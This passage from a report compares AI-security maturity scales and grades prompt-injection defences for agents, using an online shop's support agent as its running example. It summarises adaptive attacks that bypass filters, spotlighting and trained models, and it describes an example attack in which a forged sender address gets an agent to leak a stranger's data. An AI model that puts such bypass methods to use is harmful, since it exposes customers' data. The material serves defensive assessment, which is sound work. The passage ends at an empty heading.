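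Mogull (2026) writes in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the model's categories and level definitions drew more than 600 public comments and suggestions, but the control objectives had not had a public review when the model was released. Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, called that review the next phase and expected the objectives to keep changing. Assessors grade companies against these objectives, so a report should state which version of them the assessor used.

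### The SANS model

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, released its AI Security Maturity Model on 12 May 2026. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) divides the model into three pillars. "Protect" covers the security of a company's AI systems, "Utilize" covers how its security team uses AI, and "Govern" covers policy and oversight. The model has five stages, from "Unaware / Ad Hoc" to "Optimizing / Adaptive".

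The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) turns this into 15 questions, five per pillar, each with a score from 0 to 5. Three of them bear directly on agents:

- Question 3 covers credentials and access to tools. A company scores 2 if some agents have distinct credentials but their access is not consistently limited. It scores 3 if every agent has a distinct identity, limited access and a documented human owner.
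- Question 4 covers testing against prompt injection and other attacks. A company scores 2 if its standard penetration tests include AI systems but do not test them deeply. For a 3, it needs basic imitation of real attacks, with its defences mapped to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.
- Question 5 covers security during development. Real-time detection of prompt injection and guardrails on agents' calls to other systems appear at a score of 4.

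No question is specifically about output checks. The closest is question 5, which mentions runtime guardrails, so a company could get a good result without an assessor asking whether its agent's replies contain other people's data.

The step from 2 to 3 on question 3 is one of the clearest indicators in any of these scales. Because of the word "every", one forgotten agent keeps a company at 2. An assessor can verify the answer by comparing a list of agents with a list of accounts. At the shop, the support agent's shared database key would rule out a 3.

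Cochran combines the pillars with weights that depend on the industry. By default, Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30%. Two caps then apply. The overall stage may exceed neither the Govern score nor the lowest pillar score by more than one. If $P$, $U$ and $G$ are the three pillar scores, and rounding is left aside, the result is

$$S = \min\bigl(0.35P + 0.30U + 0.35G,\; G+1,\; \min(P,U,G)+1\bigr)$$

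The cap for Govern has no effect of its own in this formula, because the lowest of the three scores can never be higher than $G$. The cap for the lowest pillar does have an effect, and it can penalise a company that protects its agents well. For example, two retailers might both score 4 on Govern. The first scores 4 on Protect but only 1 on Utilize, because its security team makes little use of AI, and the cap reduces its weighted score from 3.1 to 2. The second scores 2 on Protect and 4 on Utilize, and the cap reduces its weighted score from 3.3 to 3. The second retailer ends up a stage higher although its agents are less well protected.

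The Cloud Security Alliance avoids this by leaving a security team's own use of AI almost entirely out of its model. With the SANS model, a customer who wants to know about a company's agents should ask for the Protect score and, preferably, the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5. The caps compare whole pillars, so they cannot reveal a weak answer inside one. For example, answers of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 3 in Protect average 3, even though the zero means nobody has tested any agent for prompt injection.

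SANS puts more weight on evidence than the other two. A company that can describe what it does but cannot point to a document, policy or metric should give itself at most 2 on any question. In its announcement, SANS Institute (2026) contends that a 30-person company that is at Stage 2 and has evidence for it is more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documentation.

The evidence rule is reasonable for assessors, because an outsider has no other way to tell a true claim from a false one. It would need incident data to support it as a claim about security, since a properly limited database key stops an attacker whether or not anyone wrote the limit down. The rule is also easy to satisfy with weak evidence. A policy that says agents receive narrow keys counts as a document, but a single query with the support agent's key would show more about what the key can access. SANS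 sells training, and its tool ends with an offer to plan a training path, so it has an interest in companies finding gaps.

### The three models compared

The AIMA entries for the four kinds of control are the interpretation given above.

| | OWASP AIMA | Cloud Security Alliance model | SANS model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Eight domains, two streams | Twelve categories in three domains | Three pillars, five questions each |
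| Steps | Levels 1 to 3, with a Level 0 below | Levels 1 to 5, no objectives at Level 1 | Stages 1 to 5, answers scored 0 to 5 |
| Prompt injection | Threat assessment, security testing | Application security, incident response | Questions 4 and 5 |
| Tool limits | Security architecture | Application security | Questions 3 and 5 |
| Credentials | Secure deployment | Identity and access management | Question 3 |
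| Output checks | Security requirements and their tests | Application security, data security | Only implied, in question 5 |
| What separates two levels | A yes to every question at the next level | Reconciling sources by hand marks Level 2, not Level 3 | Distinct credentials for some agents score 2; for every agent, with limited access and an owner, 3 |
| Evidence | Verified only in a detailed assessment | Listed for each objective | Needed for any score above 2 |

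The same level number means different things on different scales. Level 3 is the highest level in AIMA but the middle level on the other two scales, where many companies can reasonably stop at it. Customers therefore learn very little from a supplier that advertises "Level 3" without naming the scale.

For an organisation with many agents, the Cloud Security Alliance's categories cover the four kinds of control most completely, although the model's objectives were its least reviewed part at release. The SANS questions are quicker to answer and have more precise descriptions of each score. AIMA suits a company that already uses SAMM or wants to assess privacy and fairness at the same time.

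### What a programme grade leaves open

The Cloud Security Alliance says its model does not determine whether a particular AI project is secure. Suppose the shop belongs to a retail group with twenty agents. Nineteen have narrow keys, logs and regular tests, but the support agent went live before the group wrote its rules and still uses the shared key. An assessor who samples five agents at random has a 75% chance of missing it. The group could then receive a good grade for identity even though anyone who emails the shop could obtain a stranger's address. Conversely, a small company with no AI committee or written policy could receive a poor grade even if its only agent has a key that opens only the sender's orders.

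Even for the programme as a whole, the grade is based on a small number of objectives. The Alliance describes them as representative, not exhaustive, and says that meeting one suggests, but doesn't prove, that a company is at or near a level. This is reasonable evidence if companies meet the objective because their wider practice is good, but it is weaker if they work towards the objective itself. The Alliance encourages them to do so by recommending the objectives for planning improvements. A company that reconciles three lists only because the scale mentions it may have none of the habits that the exercise is supposed to reveal. The Alliance also lets companies replace an objective with another that represents the same level, which makes the scale easier to use internally but harder to use for comparing suppliers.

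The Alliance advises most organisations against aiming for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only slightly. It suggests Levels 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories for many enterprises, and Levels 2 to 3 for smaller organisations or those new to AI. Cochran sets targets by how a company uses AI, with Stage 2 for companies that use only basic AI features and Stage 3 or above for most that process regulated data or offer AI to customers. The shop would be in the second group despite its size, because strangers can write to its agent.

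*CEDAR-42001* builds this judgement into the grade. It sets each practice's target according to the harm a failure could cause, then compares that target with the organisation's actual level. Under such a scheme, the shop could accept a modest grade for an agent that drafts product descriptions but treat the same grade as a failure for the one that handles addresses and refunds.

Verification remains the common weakness. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that standards have multiplied while organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance. For a single agent, the Alliance refers assessors to its controls matrix and questionnaire. OWASP's instruments for single agents include the framework for individual agent workflows described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* and the AI Security Verification Standard, which sorts its requirements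 into three verification levels.

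## Scales that grade a single agent deployment

Despite its name, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model grades agents one at a time, so a retail group's support agent and its agent for product descriptions could get different results. The model comes from OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers. It is a matrix that compares the kind of agent deployed with how well the company governs the agent, and it marks some combinations as unfit to run.

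### The OWASP adoption matrix

Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security co-led the work and presented the matrix on 4 June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), he said most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, and their governance is still suited to AI copilots while their teams run custom agents. The deployment axis therefore sorts agents into tiers by how a company obtains and builds them. The examples in the table are invented.

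| Tier | Kind of agent | Example in a retail group |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 Shadow AI | Staff use it without the company's knowledge or approval | A buyer pastes contracts into a personal chatbot account |
| AT1 Vendor-embedded assistant | The vendor controls it completely | The writing assistant in an office suite |
| AT2 Platform-integrated | An AI platform works with the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code | A search assistant for the staff handbook |
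| AT3 Citizen developer agent | Someone sets it up without writing code, and it acts on real company data | A clerk's workflow for processing returns |
| AT4 Code-executing agent | It writes code and runs it with local or cloud privileges | The web team's coding agent |
| AT5 Custom in-house agent | The company builds it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries | The support agent |

The governance axis has these levels:

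- At Level 0, nobody in the company recognises that agents bring risks of their own. There is little logging, and staff treat an incident like any other IT problem.
- At Level 1, pilot projects run without defined limits on the agent's autonomy or rules for when it must hand over to a person. The company has a general AI policy and occasionally attacks its own systems.
- At Level 2, formal policies apply, a named person is responsible, and people approve high-impact decisions. The company keeps logs and an inventory of AI components but checks them only periodically.
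- At Level 3, dashboards show unusual behaviour in real time, staff can stop an agent with a kill switch, and software enforces machine-readable policies.

Each cell of the matrix is green if the governance suits the agent, yellow if security staff may not fully see what the agent does, and red if the governance is inadequate. "Don't operate in the red cells," Fogel warned. A company with an agent in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the company's existing controls are enough.

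Published accounts differ on the size of the matrix. Infosecurity Magazine lists the six tiers and four levels above, while a Cloud Security Alliance note lists nine tiers, AT0 to AT8, and five levels. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* also includes a Level 4, "adaptive governance", in which a company keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and regulations change. The larger version is probably the complete one, because Infosecurity Magazine's own description of the axes mentions multi-agent and federated systems and "adaptive automated enforcement", which are missing from its lists. The level names also vary. Infosecurity Magazine calls Level 1 "experimentation without guardrails", while VPN Central calls it "initial awareness". An assessor should record the name and number of each tier and level, and the edition of the OWASP report.

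### The support agent in the matrix

The online shop rents its model from a provider, but it built the surrounding program and chose the tools and the database key. By Infosecurity Magazine's definitions, its support agent belongs in AT5. If the shop has a general AI policy and once paid for a day of simulated attacks, but nobody has decided which requests the agent must pass to a person, its governance is at Level 1. The cell for AT5 at Level 1 is very probably red, since Fogel complained about custom agents governed by rules meant for simpler tools.

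The shop could invest in governance and reach Level 2 by naming an owner, writing a policy and having a person approve high-impact decisions. This would stop the attack on the former partner only if the policy listed sending an address as high-impact and the approver noticed that the address belonged to someone else. At Level 3, a kill switch could limit the number of victims but probably wouldn't protect the first one. Narrowing the key's permissions is cheaper and more effective.

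The level descriptions don't cover how much access a key grants, so the shop could in principle reach Level 3 with the shared key still in place. Fogel lists better identity controls among the measures agents need, including short-lived credentials and cryptographic proof of which agent took an action. An assessor who uses the matrix should check these controls separately.

The tiers are also a poor guide to danger. An in-house agent that drafts product descriptions is in AT5 with the support agent, even though it can't access customers' data. A returns workflow that a clerk put together in AT3 could expose as many addresses as the support agent. VPN Central reports that OWASP treats autonomy as a separate property that applies across all its categories of agent. This helps, but a supervised agent with a broad key can still leak data if its supervisor misses the leak. The tiers are more useful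 for working out who can fix a problem. In AT1 the vendor controls the tools and the identity, so a customer can do little more than change settings or switch vendors, while in AT5 the shop can fix the key itself.

A company can place only the agents it knows about. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a briefing in which only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The consortium behind AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, produced the briefing and benefits if the problem looks large. Even if the true share is much higher, many companies would fill in the matrix partly by guesswork. OWASP's John Sotiropoulos recommends that companies first find the most advanced agents in use, then deal with the riskiest work.

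### Evidence for a place in the matrix

Two companies can claim the same cell on different grounds. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme imagines two that both claim Level 3, one because its own testers vouched for it and the other because outsiders attacked its agents and published reproducible evidence. He compares the difference to that between SOC 2 Type I reports, in which the auditor describes how a company has designed its controls, and Type II reports, in which the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of time.

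Saleme would add a third axis for the type of evidence. He takes five classes from an evaluation of payment systems for agents:

- E1: someone has read the documentation or inspected the system without running it.
- E2: a tester has watched how the running system responds to a request at the point of entry.
- E3: a tester has watched what happens when the payment settles.
- E4: a tester has replayed attacks and checked whether their effects persist.
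- E5: a tester has confirmed that one context cannot affect another, using both positive and negative controls.

Each class of evidence can support claims only up to a certain strength. If a tester asks the shop's refund tool for £500 and gets an error message, the message is E2 evidence that the tool rejected the request. To claim that no money moved, the tester has to check the payment provider's records, which would be E3 evidence. According to Saleme, the most common failure in writing about agent security is to claim from E2 evidence alone that a system enforces a limit.

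His proposal comes from a blog post and is not part of OWASP's model. The post's title refers to who validated a claim, but its five classes describe how someone tested it, and an assessor should keep the two apart. The shop's own staff could produce E4 evidence, and an outside auditor who only reads policies would produce E1, so a customer should ask both who validated a claim and how they tested it.

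### A standard an agent can pass or fail

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* avoids some of this vagueness because its requirements are narrow enough to test. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters. OWASP modelled it on its older standard for web applications and leaves governance and risk assessment to other frameworks.

Seven of the chapters correspond fairly directly to the four places for a control:

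- What the model reads: input validation; memory, embeddings and vector databases (stores of text that the agent searches by meaning); adversarial robustness.
- Actions: orchestration and agentic security; MCP security.
- Credentials: access control and identity.
- What leaves the agent: model behaviour, output control and safety assurance.

The remaining chapters cover training data, changes to the model over its life, infrastructure, the supply chain, and monitoring. The shop doesn't train its model, so it would have to ask the provider for evidence on training data. OWASP suggests that companies cite individual requirements when they evaluate vendors, and the shop could do that in its request.

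Every requirement has a verification level. Level 1 is the baseline for all AI applications, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing systems and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The shop should choose Level 2 because its agent receives messages from customers and handles their addresses. A bank that ran the same program would probably choose Level 3 because its industry is regulated.

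A verification level is therefore a target that a company sets before the assessment, according to what is at stake. A maturity level is a result that the company receives afterwards. Three invented requirements for credentials, which are not OWASP's wording, illustrate the difference:

- Level 1: the agent has an account of its own.
- Level 2: the agent's key opens only the records of the customer it is serving.
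- Level 3: a stolen copy of the key does not work outside the program that holds it.

The shop fails at its chosen level while it uses the shared key, even if it plans to replace the key next quarter. Once it limits the key's permissions and gives the agent its own account, it passes, and it has no reason to move to Level 3 unless the stakes rise. An assessor using a maturity scale would instead check whether the retail group routinely gives all its agents keys with limited permissions. A group with excellent routines could still sensibly leave an internal tool at verification Level 1.

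Requirement 9.4.3 of version 1.0 shows that the standard is precise but narrow. It reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can clearly determine whether the shop complies by comparing the dates it issued new keys with its written schedule. But the shop could comply by replacing its shared key on the first of every month, and the attack on the former partner would work just as well with each new key. The requirement also sets no maximum interval between rotations. Meeting one requirement is therefore weak evidence that the shop's credentials are secure overall.

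An assessor can check a rotation schedule completely but not a model's robustness. OWASP's research wiki helps with such differences by describing, for each requirement, the threat it addresses, the steps and evidence for checking that it is met, and the limits of current tools.

Assessors also need the right edition, because a number taken from a draft could refer to a different requirement in the release. The released chapter 9 is titled "Orchestration and Agentic Security". An unofficial copy titled *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, whose first section is about limiting runaway loops and costs, appears to be an earlier draft. OWASP recommends including the version in every reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbers may change again. It keeps the released text locked and is preparing version 1.01 separately.

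### A certificate, a questionnaire and a severity score

AIUC-1, Google's self-assessment and OWASP's AIVSS sound similar to the instruments above but produce different kinds of result.

AIUC-1 leads to a certificate that a supplier can show to customers. Its consortium argues that NIST's AI risk framework and ISO 42001 give companies committees and documentation but omit the technical controls that agents need, such as checks on tool-call arguments, logs of prompt injection and tests of containment. OWASP's Agentic AI Security Initiative has published a two-way mapping between AIUC-1's requirements and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A customer worried about the shared key could start from "Identity and Privilege Abuse", find the matching requirements and ask the supplier how it met them.

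Evidence for certification is still limited. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that early adopters of technical standards for AI security report faster procurement and clearer preparation for audits. Those benefits are commercial, and he acknowledged that nobody has yet done a controlled comparison of incident rates. He also cited his lab's finding that fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker retrains the model, bypassed Claude Haiku's safeguards in 72% of cases and GPT-4o's in 57%. That finding supports controls outside the model in general, but a customer who emails the shop cannot retrain its model. Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which published a case study on implementing such controls at a financial firm.

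Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), takes a few minutes. Its seven yes-or-no questions cover the agent's identity and credentials, its records, human oversight, the model's built-in safeguards, limits on the agent's tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing for prompt injection. The result shows which of these measures are in place and which need consideration, and relates them to two risks: rogue actions (operations the user did not intend) and disclosure of sensitive data. The assessment gives no score, and Google presents it as a way to start conversations.

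The identity question is the most useful one for the shop. Google describes an agent that has its own identity with "well-scoped credentials", and the shared key clearly doesn't fit that description. Other questions are too easy to answer with yes. The shop could say yes to testing after sending its agent one hostile email. The screening question asks about both attacks in incoming requests and leaks in replies, so a shop that screens for only one can't answer accurately. The assessment is useful for finding missing controls, but it can't show how well existing ones work.

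OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates how severe a weakness is, so a high score is bad, unlike a high maturity level. It scores weaknesses in agents in roughly the way that the mcp-remote flaw was scored 9.6 out of 10, and adds factors for how an agent can amplify the harm. A team that has found both the shared key and an undeserved £40 refund could use the scores to decide which to fix first. Version 0.8 also links its risks to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications and defines a machine-readable report format, so a team can track findings alongside its other security bugs. A low score for one finding doesn't mean that the agent is well protected, because it may have other weaknesses that nobody has found.

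### An illustrative five-level scale

The five-level scale below grades how reliable a single control is on one agent, from a sentence in the prompt to a tested and monitored limit. None of the instruments above does this. The scale is this report's own illustration, not a published standard. Its example is the shop's rule that the agent may look up only the sender's own orders.

| Level | State of the control | The shop's lookup rule |
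|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent or left to the prompt | The instructions tell the agent to discuss only the sender's orders |
| 2 | Present but partial or unmeasured | The lookup tool checks the sender's address, but a second tool that searches by order number does not |
| 3 | Enforced outside the model on every path | The database returns only the sender's orders, whichever tool sends the query |
| 4 | Also tested against adaptive attacks, with figures | Testers who know the rule have tried to get around it and report how many attempts they made and how many worked |
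| 5 | Also retested at every change and monitored, with an automatic stop | A new model, prompt or tool triggers the tests again, and the agent stops if another customer's record appears in its input |

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Level 4 requires more than a count of attempts because such an attack might still succeed. Against the lookup rule, for example, a tester might forge the former partner's email address as the sender and set a different reply address. The database would return her orders, as the rule allows, and the agent would send them to the attacker. If this worked, it would show that the rule doesn't hold on every path, and the control would fall back to Level 2 until the shop found a better way to verify the sender.

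Most of the scale is borrowed. Its levels build on one another, an idea that goes back to the Capability Maturity Model, and a control must meet every condition up to its level, as in OWASP's AIMA. The words "every path" follow the SANS question on credentials, which covers every agent. Enforcement outside the model follows David C's advice and Google's preference for deterministic limits on access. Level 4 combines the OWASP AI Exchange's practice of reporting success rates with Saleme's principle that a claim should be no stronger than its evidence.

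Level 5's live monitoring and kill switch come from the OWASP matrix, and its retesting rule comes from Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password. In Help Net Security, she recommends that every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration automatically start a prepared set of attacks, after which experts investigate only the meaningful differences. The cost may be manageable, since Koyejo's lab reports that automated selection of attacks cut computing costs by 42 to 58% compared with naive approaches. An attacker who learns what triggers the automatic kill switch could use it to shut down the shop's support, so the shop needs staff who can answer the mail by hand.

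The scale puts enforcement before testing because testers can confirm that a database rule works but not that a model will resist the next attack. A model trained to resist prompt injection can't rise above Level 2 on that basis alone, even with excellent test results, because nothing outside the model makes it comply. This order is a judgement, and some would reverse it, since a well-tested model may prevent more attacks than an untested database rule with a mistake in it.

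The scale measures how reliably a rule holds, not whether the rule is strict enough. A refund limit of £5,000 could reach Level 5 and still be high enough to ruin the shop, so an assessor should write the rule next to the grade. The company also has to decide which level each agent needs. Wang recommends continuous attack testing for agents with access to sensitive data or production systems, and standard controls with periodic samples for the rest. On that basis, the support agent should aim for Level 5 on its lookup rule, while the agent that drafts product descriptions could stop much lower.

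## Grading defences against prompt injection

Defences against prompt injection differ in what they depend on. If the online shop adds a warning to its agent's instructions, the warning works only if the model follows it. If the shop buys a filter, the filter works only if a second model detects the attack. If the shop builds the program so that text from an email can never choose a tool, the attack fails even when it fools the model completely. The illustrative scale ranks this last kind of defence highest. Test results mostly support that order, but also show that such designs can prevent an agent from doing much of its job.

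A useful test reports both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Both are needed because an agent that ignores every email would have an attack success rate of zero but couldn't complete any task that requires reading email.

The attacks also need to be adaptive, meaning chosen to suit the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model. They used automated searches with large computing budgets and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero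 in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the team largely kept each one's original test setup and the setups differed.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model to ignore commands in customers' emails. A slightly more elaborate one, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text so that the model keeps following the request. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted injections. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

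Newer models have the same weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using a program that learns from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave away all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too, but took longer. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it.

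### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the operator's instructions. Nasr and colleagues got past it more than 95% of the time with an automated search, and their human contestants found 265 successful attacks.

Alpay and Alpay tested a similar defence in their benchmark, AgentSecBench. Its 576 runs, including controls, cover three kinds of attack: a command hidden in a document, another tenant's secret in the model's input, and tool output that names a forbidden action. Each of the six setups faced 48 attacks, of which 18 succeeded with no defence and 21 with markings. Markings reduced the forbidden actions from 15 to 11 out of 16 but increased the leaked secrets from three to nine. With so few attacks on two very small models, the results don't prove that markings do harm, but they give no reason to rely on them.

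The benchmark also records whether a defence has removed the forbidden item from the model's input, which Alpay and Alpay call closing the channel. Markings never close a channel. One defence removed other tenants' records, which closed that channel, and no secrets leaked. But it left tool output unchanged, and all 16 forbidden-action attacks succeeded. Only all the controls combined closed every channel and stopped every attack. That result is partly true by construction, since a model can hardly repeat a secret it never received. The benchmark also included no adaptive attacks.

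Closure is still useful to an assessor because anyone can verify it by reading the model's input. If the shop says its agent can't disclose other customers' addresses, the assessor can search a sample of inputs for those addresses. If any appear, the claim depends on how the model behaves.

### Filters that screen the input

A filter is usually a small model, trained on ordinary text and known attacks, that blocks whatever it classifies as an injection. Adaptive attacks got past filters from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The automated search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which someone emailing the shop would not, so these figures are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve. However, the human contestants also succeeded in every case the team evaluated,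 even with limited information. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Another kind of detector, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats the outside text as their cause. An automated search for attacks defeated it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. A supplier therefore gains only a little protection by keeping a filter's workings secret.

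Filters also block legitimate text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which outside text contains helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before checkout. The agent completed almost none of them with the Protect AI filter or PIGuard in place. The shop would have the same problem, because nearly every email to a support mailbox asks the agent to do something.

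Two filters can stop the same share of attacks but differ widely in how many tasks they let the agent complete. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a test in which either of two filters cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%. The agent completed 40% of its tasks with a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 90% with PromptArmor, which uses a large model to find suspected instructions and cut them out.

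Even a defence that leaves most tasks intact may make the agent skip text it needs. Suppose a customer pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether the shop really sent it. The agent should read the message without obeying it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests whether a model processes an injected instruction as data or ignores it altogether. Models often became safer by ignoring more, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two behaviours. An assessor could check for this by sending the agent a few emails like the customer's.

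### Models trained to resist

Developers can also train a model to follow the user's request and treat commands in outside text as data. Meta SecAlign was trained this way. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test, but 96% of the time when Nasr and colleagues adapted them. They compared this result with earlier work on image recognition, where training helped only if developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against attacks of the same kind.

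Later work suggests that this approach also helps language models. *SecPO* (2026) trains a model on optimised attacks and reports that this reduced the success of adaptive attacks roughly tenfold, while utility stayed close to that of the undefended model. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the same attacks also helped to protect a larger one. Recent commercial models also resist many older attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, every configuration, including the undefended model, stopped all the attacks selected from an existing benchmark, and the configurations differed only on newly written cases.

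Resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models still follow injected instructions when the attacker adapts. A customer comparing two models for an agent should prefer the one with better results under adaptive attack, but should not expect either to resist every attack.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

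*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will continue to fool models. It proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. Agents restricted in this way cannot do everything a user might ask.

#### The dual-LLM pattern

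An early design of this kind comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools. At the shop, it could work like this:

1. The program gives the privileged model the shop's own instruction to answer the newest email about an order.
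2. The privileged model asks for the customer's account address from the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores the address under the label ACCOUNT and shows the privileged model only the label.
5. The privileged model requests a lookup for ACCOUNT. The orchestrator fills in the real address and runs the lookup.

If the email contains a command to export the whole customer list, nothing happens, because the model that reads the command can't call a tool. But the man looking for his former partner can succeed without an extra tool call, by getting the quarantined model to return her address in step 3 instead of his own. The plan then runs as intended and sends him her order.

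#### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap when they presented CaMeL in 2025, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges. CaMeL keeps the two models but also tracks where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
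2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it in a structured form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from an untrusted source count as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

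The shop could write a policy that permits a lookup only for an address that its mail system supplies as the verified sender, not for one taken from the text of an email. The former partner's address would carry the wrong tag, so the interpreter would refuse the lookup even if no part of the system recognised the email as an attack.

CaMeL has several known gaps. Someone has to write its policies and keep them up to date. If a policy asks a person to approve doubtful actions, that person may start to approve everything. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly, one of them through error messages (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent false text. If an injection makes the quarantined model write that refunds take a year, that text may reach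 the customer.

Because each policy applies to a single tool call, it also can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every complaint it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the entire plan against such rules before any tool runs.

#### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual-LLM pattern and "code-then-execute", the idea behind CaMeL. The last column combines their warnings with inferences from how each pattern works.

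| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and passes on only a checked value, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
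| Dual LLM | The model that reads outside text has no tools | Change the values it extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then handles the outside data | Change data inside the program, unless a policy checks it |
| Context-minimisation | The program removes the user's request from the model's input once it has served its purpose | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

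*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* supports its patterns with design analysis and ten case studies. For a customer service chatbot, it suggests the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns, not a dual LLM. The shop's mailbox illustrates why. In CaMeL, the privileged model plans from a request that the system treats as trusted, but the shop's requests come from strangers. The shop would have to supply the trusted request itself, so it would need one standard plan for all emails or one for each category.

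With an action-selector, the shop could allow three actions: send the sender the status of their latest order, send them a refund form, or pass the email to an employee. The program would fill in the sender's identity and write the reply from a template. An injection could make the agent send a customer the wrong form but could not reveal someone else's address. The agent would also be much less useful, since an employee would have to handle an email about both a late parcel and a wrong invoice.

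### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of what CaMeL costs vary widely. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It also used almost three times as many tokens. Other tests show a much higher cost:

- On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL's utility fell by half, to 37.5%, once its policies were enforced, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).
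- On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks.
- In *AgentDyn*, CaMeL's utility dropped severely.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has read something, whereas all of theirs do. A design that fixes the plan in advance will therefore do well on AgentDojo and badly on their tasks. The shop should test any such design on a sample of its own old emails, including those where the right response depends on the order record.

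Some of the loss in utility is avoidable. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it sees any, so it needs a description of the output's format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that adding it was necessary for reasonable utility and describes the work as a modest one-time job. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a rival design, Randori, which resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies enforced. Randori's developers produced these figures themselves, using a fixed set of attacks.

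### Whether these designs survive adaptive attacks

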